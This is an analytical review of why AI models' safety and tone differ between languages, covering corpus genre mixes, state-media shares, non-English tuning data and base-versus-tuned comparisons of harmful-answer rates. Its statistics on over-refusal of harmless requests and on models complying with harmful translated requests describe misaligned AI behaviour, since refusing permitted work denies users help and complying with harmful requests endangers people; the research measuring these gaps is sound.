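Laippala and colleagues drew random pages from Common Crawl in eight languages and labelled them by hand, avoiding both classifier errors and the difference between Google and Common Crawl. They labelled 161 pages in Hindi and 317 in Chinese. The first two columns of figures below give the shares of the main genres. The last two show what would remain after a hypothetical quality filter that keeps 80% of informational pages, 10% of persuasive pages and 50% of everything else.

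| Genre | Hindi | Chinese | Hindi, filtered | Chinese, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 50.9% | 26.5% | 49.1% | 31.3% |
| Persuasion | 7.5% | 32.8% | 1.4% | 7.7% |
| Informational description | 16.1% | 18.3% | 24.9% | 34.5% |
| Everything else | 25.5% | 22.4% | 24.6% | 26.4% |

To sum up the difference in one number, a researcher can add the gaps between the two languages, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

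D = ½ Σ |Hindi share − Chinese share|.

Before filtering, D is about 28%, so about 28 of every 100 Hindi pages would have to change genre to match the Chinese mix. The samples are small, but the 24-point gap in narrative text is too large to be explained by chance, since its margin of error is about 9 points. The 2-point gap in informational text could be due to chance.

The filter reduces D to about 18%, mainly by removing Chinese sales pages and other persuasive pages. But it also widens the gap between the two languages' shares of informational text from 2 points to nearly 10, even though it treats each genre the same way in both languages. Persuasive pages were a third of the Chinese sample, so removing most of them raises the share of everything that remains. If the developer filtered only the Chinese text, because Hindi text was scarcer, informational pages would make up 35% of the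 Chinese text and 16% of the Hindi.

Wettig and colleagues found that filters used in practice also change the mix of formats. According to Idahl and colleagues, one common method keeps text to which a model trained on Wikipedia assigns high probability, which penalises conversation and technical writing. A popular filter for educational value favours history and science over entertainment and travel. Myntti and colleagues avoided the cleaned version of HPLT in their experiments because cleaning might remove some genres more than others. An audit of raw web pages can therefore misrepresent the text a model was trained on.

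Counting pages can also mislead, because a model learns from tokens and some genres have longer pages. In Repo and colleagues' samples, informational pages made up 21% of the French pages and 28% of the Swedish ones. But they averaged 1,446 words in French and 323 in Swedish, so they supplied about 43% of the French words and only 19% of the Swedish. These word shares are rough, because a few very long documents pull up the French average, but they show that counting words instead of pages can reverse the ranking of two languages.

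Even the genre shares in Hindi are uncertain. Laippala and colleagues ran a classifier over Oscar, an older web corpus, and it labelled the vast majority of documents in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Urdu as narrative. When people labelled Hindi pages by hand, about half were narrative. Laippala and colleagues suggest that how the data was collected and processed may partly explain this.

### Who published the text

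Two corpora with the same genres can come from very different publishers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, measured how much web text comes from state media, meaning news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. They started with State Media Monitor, a database that rates governments' control over such outlets. They used a language model to suggest the outlets' web addresses and checked them by hand, then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb-2 and in FineWeb, Hugging Face's English corpus.

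The result was 118 million articles in 114 languages, or 58 million without the copies of the same article from different crawls. A model's training data may also contain such copies.

The table gives state media's share of FineWeb-2 pages in seven languages. It also shows how much of that share came from outlets whose editorial line the government controls, rather than from independent public broadcasters.

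| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

State media supplied only 1.0% of pages in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Both languages have many state media pages, but they have far more pages from other sources. A government can therefore supply a large share of a small language's web text with a modest number of articles.

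The two columns need to be read together because Belarusian and Nynorsk have almost the same share of state media, but in Nynorsk it all comes from independent broadcasters. The label "controlled" also doesn't identify which government controls an outlet. In 2025 the database reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia as controlled, so the controlled pages in one language may come from rival states.

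In English, state media's share of all pages fell from 0.36% in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025, but the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%. Li and colleagues attribute a jump in 2016 to more output from controlled outlets, and another in 2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. They applied each outlet's 2025 rating to every year, although an outlet's independence can change. With the 2022 ratings, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

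These figures measure who published a text, which is related to its genre but not the same. A language with many pages from state outlets probably has a lot of news reports, but those outlets also publish interviews, editorials and entertainment, and private newspapers publish news reports too. Genre labels also don't show political slant. Li and colleagues found that Russian state media wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian state media wrote that Russia annexed it.

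The audit is therefore more relevant to the positions a model takes than to its tone. Other researchers have found that further pretraining on Chinese state media makes a model more favourable to China's government, but a high share of such text would not by itself make a model warmer or less rigorous. The audit also misses state media that broadcast mainly on radio and television and have little web presence, as in India, so it is of little use for Hindi.

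### Professional writing in commercial models

The mix of genres in open corpora differs between languages, in some cases greatly, which supports the first step of the genre explanation. However, these corpora do not show what Claude or any other closed model was trained on. The developers of closed models do not publish genre shares by language, and they may filter web text in their own ways, license books and journalism, or repeat some sources. Anthropic's suggestion that some languages may be overrepresented in professional writing is therefore untested for its own models.

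Researchers could test a version of it on open corpora, but they would first have to define professional writing, which is not one of the usual genres. Professionals write most news reports, research articles, legal terms and sales pages, yet these differ greatly in warmth and rigor. The main classes are also too broad. Narrative includes both news and personal blogs, so the half of the Hindi sample that is narrative could be mostly professional or mostly not.

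A test would need reliable counts of the subclasses in both Hindi and Russian. Henriksson and colleagues' classifier scored 79% in Hindi, but Russian was not among the 16 languages they tested, so someone would first have to label a sample of Russian pages.

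## Finding out how much safety and preference data is not in English

The tuning-coverage explanation can be right only if developers teach refusals and preferences mostly in English. Researchers can audit open pretraining corpora themselves, but for post-training data they depend largely on what developers disclose. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models whose developers had published a report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and testing.

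### What developers disclose

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives an unusually detailed breakdown of its tuning data. Examples labelled "multilingual" made up 3.01% of the SFT data and 5.19% of the human preference comparisons, while general English made up 53% and 82%. Most of the rest was code and reasoning. The multilingual SFT data was in German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai, so an even split would give each language about 0.4% of the SFT examples.

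These figures are of little use for estimating how much safety data is not in English, because the SFT breakdown covers only what Meta calls its "helpfulness" mix and the preference breakdown has no separate category for safety. Meta also did not disclose the languages of the safety data for Llama 2 Chat, its 2023 chatbot.

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, publishes the data behind its OLMo models. OLMo 2 followed the recipe of Tülu 3, an earlier project at the institute. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers tried removing all multilingual data from SFT because they had not trained the model for multilingual tasks. Its successor, Olmo 3, includes some multilingual data. A breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 99,987 SFT examples and 6,523 preference pairs from Aya, a multilingual collection led by the AI company Cohere. Eight of the SFT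 datasets, including Aya, alone total 1.06 million examples, so Aya makes up less than 10% of the SFT data. By the same calculation, it makes up less than 5% of the preference pairs.

Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is at the other extreme. *Apertus* (2025) reports that 34% of its SFT examples are in a multilingual category and 23% in a regional one. But most of the regional examples are questions and answers based on Wikipedia, and African languages account for only 7,339 of 4.2 million examples. Most of the preference prompts come from OLMo 2's data, and the paper gives no breakdown of them by language.

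*Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a translation system whose base fine-tuning set is 53% English and 18% mixed-language text, most of it English with code. *Multi-SFT* (Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues, 2026) lists every dataset in its collection by language, so readers can work out the language shares for general and safety data separately.

| Data | General data not in English | Safety data not in English |
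|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SFT | 3% | Not disclosed in the breakdown |
| Llama 3, preference comparisons | 5% (may include safety) | Not separated |
| Olmo 3, SFT | Under 10% | No languages listed |
| Olmo 3, preference pairs | Under 5% | No languages listed |
| Apertus, SFT | About 57% | No languages listed |
| Apertus, preference data | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Omnilingual MT, base SFT | 29%, plus 18% mixed | No safety category |
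| Multi-SFT | 69% | 78% |

The shares for Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Apertus are approximate because they rely on the developers' categories. A "multilingual" dataset may contain some English, and a collection of real chats may contain languages other than English.

A model's safety data can be mostly in English even if a high share of its general tuning data is not. Apertus's SFT mix includes two datasets with safety examples, which together make up 1.4% of the total. If both were entirely in English, the mix's 57% non-English share would hardly change. Even in Multi-SFT, only 5,414 of 502,818 examples are about safety.

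Multilingual data's share of the examples can also differ from its share of the text a model learns from. Llama 3's multilingual SFT replies were slightly shorter than average, so they made up about 2.8% of the reply text. Meta also repeated some high-quality sources during training and used only part of others, which could raise or lower the multilingual share.

### Counting public datasets and papers

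Because developers disclose so little about safety data, researchers often cite counts of public resources instead. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78%) were only in English and 10 only in Chinese. Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one single-language dataset each, and the other 16 datasets combined English with at least one more language. One of those 16 covered 106 languages, but its test cases were machine-translated from English.

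This is good evidence of what researchers work on but weak evidence of what models learn from. Of the datasets, 112 were meant for evaluation, and only six consisted of good user-model exchanges written for training. Companies also have private data, which may have a different mix of languages.

Yong and colleagues' review of nearly 300 publications found a similar imbalance. After they removed papers that were not about the safety of language models, the yearly counts were:

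| Year | English only | Other languages or several |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 |

The gap between the number of English-only papers and the rest grew from 5 to 83. But the English-only share was 76% in 2023 and 77% in 2024, so research in other languages was growing about as fast. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared in roughly a tenth as many papers as English. About half of the English-only papers didn't name the language they studied.

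Newer datasets have added a lot of non-English material. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) released more than a million safety prompts in 44 languages, mainly for training. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026) added 5,717 evaluation prompts written in Kazakh.

Open preference data is scarcer. *CAPO* (2025) notes that several papers had described how to build multilingual preference datasets without releasing them. It instead used 100 examples for each of eight language pairs, each example matching a raw machine translation with a human-corrected version. Such examples can teach a model to prefer fluent, accurate text, but they contain little about when to refuse or how warmly to give advice.

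*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a human preference dataset in which 66% of the comparisons are not in English. Its creators knew of only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is mostly in English and Spanish. *IndoPref* (2025) has since added a preference dataset for Indonesian.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and named a shortage of native-language preference data, uneven pretraining, poor transfer and tests that ignore local culture among the causes of weaker safety in those languages. The review combines the studies' conclusions and does not measure how much each cause contributes, so it supports both the tuning-coverage and pretraining-quantity explanations without separating their effects.

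### When non-English data is English in substance

A model can learn mostly English habits even from a dataset with equal numbers of Hindi and English examples. Lemofouet and colleagues found that translation was still the main way of making safety datasets in low-resource languages.

A prompt translated into Hindi usually still concerns the people, groups and problems of the original. To measure what this leaves out, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful words in English prompts with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with generic terms in one version and local organisations, events or slurs in the other. When the wording around the blanks was the same, both versions got harmful answers about equally often, but only 40–45% of the requests that got a harmful answer in at least one version got one in both. A model trained to refuse translated requests may therefore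 still answer harmful requests that contain local references.

For tone, translated prompts are a problem because they describe situations from English-speaking cultures. Advice about a family dispute, for example, depends on what relatives expect of each other, and a translated prompt still reflects the expectations of an English-speaking family. Meta gave this as one reason for avoiding machine-translated SFT data in Llama 3, along with unnatural phrasing and biases involving names, gender and culture. It made an exception for maths problems, whose language is simple. These translated problems made up 35% of the multilingual SFT examples, while annotations by linguists and native speakers made up 2.4%, or less than 0.1% of the whole SFT mix.

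Translated answers probably do more damage to tone than to refusals. "I can't help with that" is still a refusal in Hindi, even if the translation is stiff. A warm English reply may sound too familiar or too distant if the translator picks the wrong word for "you". The quality of the examples also matters, not just their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi translations worked at least as well for tuning as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

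Developers can avoid translating answers by having a model write them in the target language, but a model trained on those answers learns the first model's habits. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents a preference dataset with over 4,000 pairs in each of 12 European languages. Models wrote the harmful requests, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of Llama 3.1 70B with its safety training disabled wrote the harmful answers. In an audit of 1,200 pairs, every preferred answer was a valid refusal. The dataset is therefore well suited to teaching refusals, but they are written in Llama's style, and it includes no examples of ordinary advice.

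Baiamonte and colleagues used a Qwen model to write the safe answers in all five of their languages. This practice is common in general tuning data too. *EstLLM* (2026) expanded its Estonian data with examples generated by Google's Gemma 3. If the generating model writes warmer answers in one language than another, the new model may learn the same difference even from a perfectly balanced dataset.

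English can also influence which answers count as better. According to *CM-Align* (2025), researchers typically have the model answer a prompt in English, then use that answer as the reference for choosing the best and worst answers in other languages. This makes sense for refusals, since a request for bomb-making instructions should get the same response in any language. For tone, it rewards the Japanese or Arabic reply that most resembles an English one. Such tuning would make replies more alike across languages if it worked fully, so it could explain by itself why Claude is warmer in Hindi than in English only if it worked better in some languages than in others.

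Human raters also bring their own norms. InstructGPT's raters were mostly English speakers, and a company that hires Hindi speakers from one city or profession would get a narrow view of Hindi speakers' norms. The Apertus developers used a model to pick out ideologically controversial prompts, then checked its judgments against 800 labels from volunteers at two Swiss universities. Pairs of volunteers agreed only 66% of the time, and people in another country might have judged different prompts controversial.

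That line mattered because the developers treated the controversial prompts differently. A model scored their answers from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, a list of 11 principles such as respectful communication and preventing harm. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. The survey does not show whether speakers of the model's many other languages would agree, or would consider the same answers respectful.

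Anthropic trains Claude with a guiding document called a constitution. In *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which countries disagree. Its answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. In a second test, Pourdavood turned the questions into requests for advice and added the user's country. Claude changed how it framed its advice but not the position it took.

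Pourdavood suggests that a constitution written within one culture may reinforce the biases of the training data. But the study did not compare Claude with the same model trained without a constitution, so the pretraining text or the raters could also explain its result. It also used English prompts. Applying one constitution in every language should, if anything, make a model's values more similar across languages, though differences could still arise if the model that judges answers applied the principles more strictly in some languages than in others.

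### Why a low share is not enough

The tuning-coverage explanation has two parts: models have little tuning data outside English, and English tuning carries over incompletely to other languages. The disclosed figures support the first part for Llama 3 and Olmo 3, which had little general tuning data outside English. Counting examples cannot show whether the second part is true. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) cites earlier work in which models tuned only on English instructions also followed instructions well in other languages.

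The share of multilingual SFT data also doesn't reliably predict which models have a safety gap between English and other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues gave several models 200 harmful English requests and translations of them into 59 other languages. Apertus 70B gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the English requests and 13.0% of the translated ones. For Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 13.0% and 5.3%. If the share of multilingual SFT data determined the gap, Apertus should have had the smaller problem outside English.

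This comparison is not a fair test of coverage because the two models had different pretraining, Llama 3.3 is a later release whose tuning data may differ from Llama 3's, and neither developer disclosed the languages of its safety examples. Neuwinger and colleagues also counted harmful answers as a share of all requests, so Llama would look safer in any language it understood poorly.

A low share of non-English tuning data may itself result from too little pretraining text in those languages. Llama 3's pretraining data was mostly English, so Meta took a copy of the partly trained model and continued pretraining it on data that was 90% multilingual, to get a model that was better at other languages and could help collect human annotations in them. A developer without the text or computing power to do this would find it harder to make good tuning data in languages that were rare in its model's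 pretraining data.

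## Comparing a base model with its tuned version in each language

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows when a gap between languages appeared, which counting tuning examples cannot show. If a model behaves similarly in English and Igbo before tuning but differently afterwards, the gap opened during post-training. If the base model already has the gap, it came from pretraining. This test takes the least compute of those available because it requires no training, but it works only when a developer has released both versions.

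### Subtracting one gap from the other

The researcher gives both versions the same requests in two languages, or two groups of languages, and gets four rates. For the harmful rate, which leaves out irrelevant answers, the calculation is:

gap = rate in low-resource languages − rate in high-resource languages

change = gap after tuning − gap before tuning

Statisticians call the result a difference in differences. It removes any error that shifts a language's rate equally in both versions. For example, if a judge always adds two points to the harmful rate in Urdu, those points are in both gaps and cancel out.

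Shen and colleagues made this comparison with Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023 and that is far behind current ones. They used five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian). The base model's harmful rate was 77.4% in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. For Meta's official chat model, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap therefore grew from 3.0 points to 21.4, a change of 18.4. (The paper prints a fall of 44.8 points for the high-resource languages, but its own rates give 41.8. The printed figure seems to start from the low-resource rate by mistake.)

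The drop in the harmful rate varied widely within the low-resource group, which the averages don't show. In Hausa the rate fell by 40 points, more than the 33 points in Chinese. It fell by 30 points in Kamba but only 15 in Urdu, which has far more text online. These figures are rough, because the chat model gave relevant answers to only 34% to 40% of the requests in each low-resource language.

Misunderstanding also changes the result if one multiplies the two rates to count answers out of all requests:

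| Llama 2 7B, answers per 100 requests | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmful | 25 | 20 |
| Base model, refused | 8 | 5 |
| Chat model, harmful | 32 | 21 |
| Chat model, refused | 58 | 16 |

By this count, Meta's tuning made the model slightly more harmful in the high-resource languages. The base model gave irrelevant answers to two-thirds of those requests, while the chat model gave relevant responses to nearly all of them and complied with about a third. The tuning still increased refusals much more in the high-resource languages than in the others.

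### Why the timing does not settle the cause

A gap between languages that first appears during tuning can still result from too little pretraining text. Meta did not disclose the languages of Llama 2's safety data, so we can't tell from its chat model whether such a gap was caused by the amount of pretraining text in a language or by how well tuning covered that language.

Shen and colleagues therefore tuned the base model themselves. They machine-translated HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public English dataset of preferred and rejected answers, so that all ten languages had the same examples. They ran SFT on this balanced data, then RLHF on the resulting model. They also ran SFT on the English examples alone.

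| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource harmful rate | Low-resource harmful rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 |
| Official chat model | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 |
| SFT on English data | 65.6% | 79.6% | 14.0 |
| SFT on balanced data | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 |
| Balanced SFT, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 |

(The paper prints 81.6% for English SFT in the low-resource languages, but its five separate rates average 79.6%.)

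After balanced SFT, a gap of 13.2 points remained. Balanced data should have closed or nearly closed it if uneven tuning data were the only cause. The training method probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. Shen and colleagues had trained only a small set of added weights, and when they trained all the model's weights instead, the low-resource rate was almost the same, at 70.0%.

They concluded that scarce pretraining text is probably the root of the problem. But the same experiments contain evidence that the choice of languages in the tuning data matters too. English SFT cut the harmful rate in English from 86% to 43%, but lowered the average across the other four high-resource languages by only 4 points. Balanced SFT, which included those languages, lowered their average by 16.5 points. In the low-resource languages, English SFT lowered the rate by 0.8 points and balanced SFT by 9.8.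 The balanced dataset was also about ten times larger, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, a model tuned only in English would have been less safe in all the other languages, including Spanish and French, where a shortage of pretraining text is a less likely cause.

The reward model's results also support the scarcity explanation. Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on the balanced comparisons and checked how often it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. It was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. A method intended to strengthen the reward model raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. RLHF makes high-scoring answers more likely, so if the scores are random in Igbo, training on them won't improve the model's answers in that language.

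Compared with balanced SFT alone, RLHF raised the harmful rate by 7.4 points in the low-resource languages and by 8.6 points in the high-resource ones, where the reward model did better than chance. The RLHF training therefore seems to have worked badly in general, and the reward model's weakness in low-resource languages does not explain all of the failure.

Machine translation errors could also explain the reward model's poor accuracy. If translation garbled both Igbo answers in a pair, little would be left to distinguish the better one, however much Igbo the model had seen in pretraining.

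*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports similar accuracy for preferences, 65% to 69% in seven languages. All seven have plenty of text, so this supports Shen and colleagues' result only for high-resource languages. The study also reports more than 70% accuracy in classifying positive and negative sentiment in most of the African languages it tested. Models can therefore learn something usable in these languages, although classifying sentiment is probably easier than recognising the safer of two answers.

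### Testing the conclusion about scarce text

Shen and colleagues tested whether more pretraining text in low-resource languages helps by applying the same balanced SFT to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining for translation. The tuned ALMA had a harmful rate of 55.0% in the high-resource languages and 68.2% in the low-resource ones. Both rates were 2.4 points lower than those of the tuned Llama 2, and they took this as evidence that the extra text helps. But the gap between the high-resource and low-resource languages was still 13.2 points.

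ALMA's training data further weakens the test. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe training ALMA in two stages. They first continued pretraining on text in German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese, Russian and English, then tuned the model on translated sentences, some from Flores-200, a collection that covers many low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues cite Flores-200 as the source of ALMA's low-resource text, but they used a checkpoint called ALMA-7B-Pretrain. According to a copy of the developers' notes on Ecosyste.ms, that checkpoint had gone through only the first stage, on 20 billion tokens.

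Of the ten languages tested, the added text therefore covered only English and Chinese, with no Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu or Mongolian. If scarcity causes the gap, we would not expect this training to close it, so the gap staying at 13.2 points is not evidence against the pretraining-quantity explanation either.

The base model's following rates are another weak point. Shen and colleagues argued that one problem was already visible after pretraining, because the base model followed 33.0% of requests in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones, where following means giving a relevant answer. But the rate was only 26% in English, compared with 29% in both Hausa and Kamba. Llama's pretraining data is mostly English, as Xu and colleagues note, so a base model that understood requests in proportion to its pretraining text would have done best in English by a wide margin. An untuned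 model's following rate seems to depend more on whether it happens to continue a request with an answer than on how well it knows the language.

The small gap in harmful rates before tuning, 3.0 points, does not show that pretraining had prepared the model equally well in all ten languages. When the base model understood a request, it already complied about four times in five, so poor knowledge of Igbo could not have reduced refusals much further.

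Translation and grading may also have affected the size of the gap after tuning. The same small translation model produced the tuning examples, the test requests and the English versions of the answers, and GPT-4 graded the answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge the noise from translation and say they could not afford a high-quality human evaluation of the harmful rate. These errors may not cancel when the model is compared before and after tuning. For example, a mistranslation that makes a request sound harmless hardly changes the result for a base model that complies anyway, but it could stop a tuned model from refusing.

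None of these experiments tests the effect of the pretraining text's genre. If the model's Igbo text came mostly from biblical websites, it would have included few requests and replies, and tuning might have failed for that reason even with much more text of the same kind. The results suggest that pretraining is one likely source of the gap, but they don't show which feature of the text was responsible.

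### Later support for the pretraining account

The view that tuning cannot fix the problem is still influential. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a "pre-training bottleneck" that makes later alignment "structurally ineffective", and recommends teaching safety during pretraining instead. The paper draws on a review of 207 studies, but its main figures match those of Shen and colleagues: a rise in harmful content from 1% to 35% and reward models with 49% to 50% accuracy in low-resource languages. These figures are not independent confirmation if the paper took them from Shen and colleagues.

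Lemofouet and colleagues also write that several studies identify pretraining coverage as the main obstacle to transfer. They cite work including Shen and colleagues and a 2025 study by Verma and Bharadwaj, which found that features relevant to safety cluster around high-resource languages inside a model. Such clustering would explain weak transfer, but it doesn't show whether more pretraining text or better tuning would fix it. The review also describes methods that made models safer in low-resource languages by editing some of their weights, without further pretraining. That would be hard to do if the models had learned nothing useful about those languages.

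*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) states the rival view in its title. On this view, a model may represent a request in a low-resource language as harmful and still fail to refuse it.

### Newer comparisons of refusals

The most recent comparison reached a different result from that of Shen and colleagues. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the base and official versions of Apertus 8B on harmful requests in 60 languages. They also tuned the base model on a mixture of general instructions and their own multilingual safety data. The figures show the share of answers that were harmful, out of all the answers the judge could score, including irrelevant ones.

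| Version of Apertus 8B | English | Average of all 60 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | 14.2% | −1.4 |
| Official tuned model | 5.5% | 10.3% | 4.8 |
| Base model with multilingual safety tuning | 3.8% | 3.3% | −0.5 |

Apertus's official tuning reduced harmful answers by about two-thirds in English but by only a quarter on average across languages, opening a gap like the one in Llama 2. But this time, tuning in many languages left almost no gap in the averages. Apertus, unlike Llama 2, was designed to be multilingual, so both results could be right. A model may need to learn a language well enough in pretraining before safety examples can work. After that, the result may depend on which languages the tuning covers. A drawback of the multilingual tuning was that the model refused 9.0% of harmless requests in English and an average of 13.5% across the 60 languages.

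The base model's figures are less certain than the others. The 95% confidence interval for English runs from 9.5% to 22.2%, and Neuwinger and colleagues flag the multilingual average as less reliable. On a second set of prompts, the judge classified 44.3% of the base model's responses to harmless requests as refusals, compared with 1.6% on the first set. An untuned model's refusal rate is unlikely to differ that much between sets, so some of these "refusals" were probably text that the judge couldn't classify.

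The measured gap also depends on the choice of judge. In a smaller sample of answers from the official model, the gap between translated and English requests was 4.1 points with the main judge, 3.5 with a second, and 1.6 in the opposite direction with a third. For the second set of prompts, the gap was about 6 points with all three judges.

The amount of text available in a language doesn't reliably predict how often a tuned model gives harmful answers in it. The tuned version of Olmo 3 7B gave harmful answers to 1.3% of requests in English, 38.6% in Korean and 4.1% in Welsh, although Korean has far more text online than Welsh. A shortage of pretraining text alone would not make Korean the worst of the three. The model may have been capable enough in Korean to comply but not have learned to refuse in it, while many of its Welsh answers may have been useless.

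Comparing only the first and last versions can also hide intermediate changes. Olmo's developers released a checkpoint from between SFT and the later stages of post-training. On the second set of prompts, that checkpoint gave harmful answers to 0.0% of English requests and an average of 5.6% across 44 languages. For the finished model, the figures were 2.2% and 15.1%. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 45.5% to 12.9% in English and from 12.0% to 3.1% on average. The later stages seem to have made the model more willing to answer in general, while reducing safety more in other languages than in English.

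Another problem is that some newer base models already refuse requests. On a test of over-refusal, the base version of Qwen3.5 refused 27.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.1% for the base version of Llama 3.1. This is probably because pretraining text now contains a lot of chatbot output or text written in that style. On 315 harmful prompts translated into Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, Qwen3.5 gave harmful answers 2.2% of the time both before and after tuning. In English, its rate fell from 0.6% to 0.0%. The remaining gap between English and the other three languages could still come from a lack of safety examples in those languages, if the model learned its English refusals from examples in the pretraining text. But a simple before-and-after comparison would lead us to attribute most of that gap to pretraining.

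Official tuned models also differ in ways that outsiders can't trace. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, and notes that undisclosed tuning data makes such results hard to explain. The paper mainly studies base models tuned for its own experiments. Comparing released versions is therefore best for finding out when a gap appeared, and gives much weaker evidence about which part of the tuning produced it.

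### Prompting a base model fairly

A base model given only a request may add a second request or write the rest of a web page instead of answering. To get answers comparable with a tuned model's, the researcher can write the start of a document that an answer would naturally continue. A short list of questions and answers works well, with two or three completed examples followed by the test question. The labels and examples should be in the language being tested, since an English label above a Hausa question might prompt an English reply.

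A base model imitates the examples it is given, so they should cover the same harmless subjects in every language, with the same length and tone, in translations that speakers have checked. A friendly Hindi example and a dry Russian one would themselves create the kind of difference the researcher wants to measure. In the main test, none of the examples should contain a refusal. In a second test, the researcher can add one refusal and see how often the model refuses new harmful requests. If it starts refusing in English but not in Igbo, the base model treats the two languages differently in a way that the main test would miss, because without the added refusal it complies with almost every request.

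The tuned model should get the same document as the base model. If only the tuned model gets a chat format, the comparison mixes the effect of the format with the effect of tuning. Testing the tuned model in its chat format as well is worthwhile, because that is how people use it.

Base models often keep writing after they have answered, so the researcher should cut off each reply where the model begins a new question. The researcher should also apply the same length limit to both versions and collect several replies to each prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues marked many of their base results as unreliable because more than half of the replies had reached the limit. The researcher should report irrelevant and unscorable replies in a separate column. The fairest comparison uses only requests that both versions understood in both languages.

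Another method avoids generated replies altogether. The researcher writes two answers to the same question, one warm and one blunt, and calculates how strongly the model favours the warm one:

m = log P(warm answer | question) − log P(blunt answer | question)

Suppose m is 1.0 in Hindi and −0.5 in Russian for the base model, and 1.5 and 0.0 for the tuned one. Tuning moved both languages towards warmth by 0.5, so the gap of 1.5 between them was already there in the base model. That gap might exist only because the blunt answer sounded less natural in Hindi. But awkward phrasing is much less likely to explain a change in the gap, because the wording is identical before and after tuning.

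### Tone and values before and after tuning

The closest published use of this method is *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), which compares the probabilities that models give to texts from different political parties. Base and tuned versions had almost the same scores, and for Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B the scores were identical. The researchers conclude that this form of political bias comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning hardly affects it. The study shows that a bias can survive tuning, but it can't explain differences between languages because the bias was very consistent across them.

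*Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) likewise found no general difference in political stance between five Western languages in its "unaligned" models, though the models differed from each other. "Unaligned" here means that the researchers had not yet tuned the models politically. At least one of them, Command R, had already been through its developer's post-training, so this result does not show how base models behave.

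Research on preferences and survey answers suggests that tuning can remove differences between groups of people. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) uses questions from the World Values Survey and reports that post-training erases variation between cultures. The models were asked to answer as people with particular backgrounds, so this variation is between described people, not between languages. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* examined a preference dataset from people in many countries. Inside the pretrained model, the answers people had chosen were clearly separate from those they had rejected, but this separation was much weaker or absent in the tuned version.

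Tuning can also widen differences. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that tuning created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, even though the same tuning improved the models' abilities in several languages.

Without a base model, researchers have to infer where a tuned model's values came from using only its answers. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) makes two predictions for Danish and Dutch. If values come from pretraining, answers in Danish should resemble those of Danes. If they come from mostly English post-training, the answers should be closer to American values. The second prediction doesn't separate the stages well, because a model could also learn American values from the English text in its pretraining data and express them in Danish.

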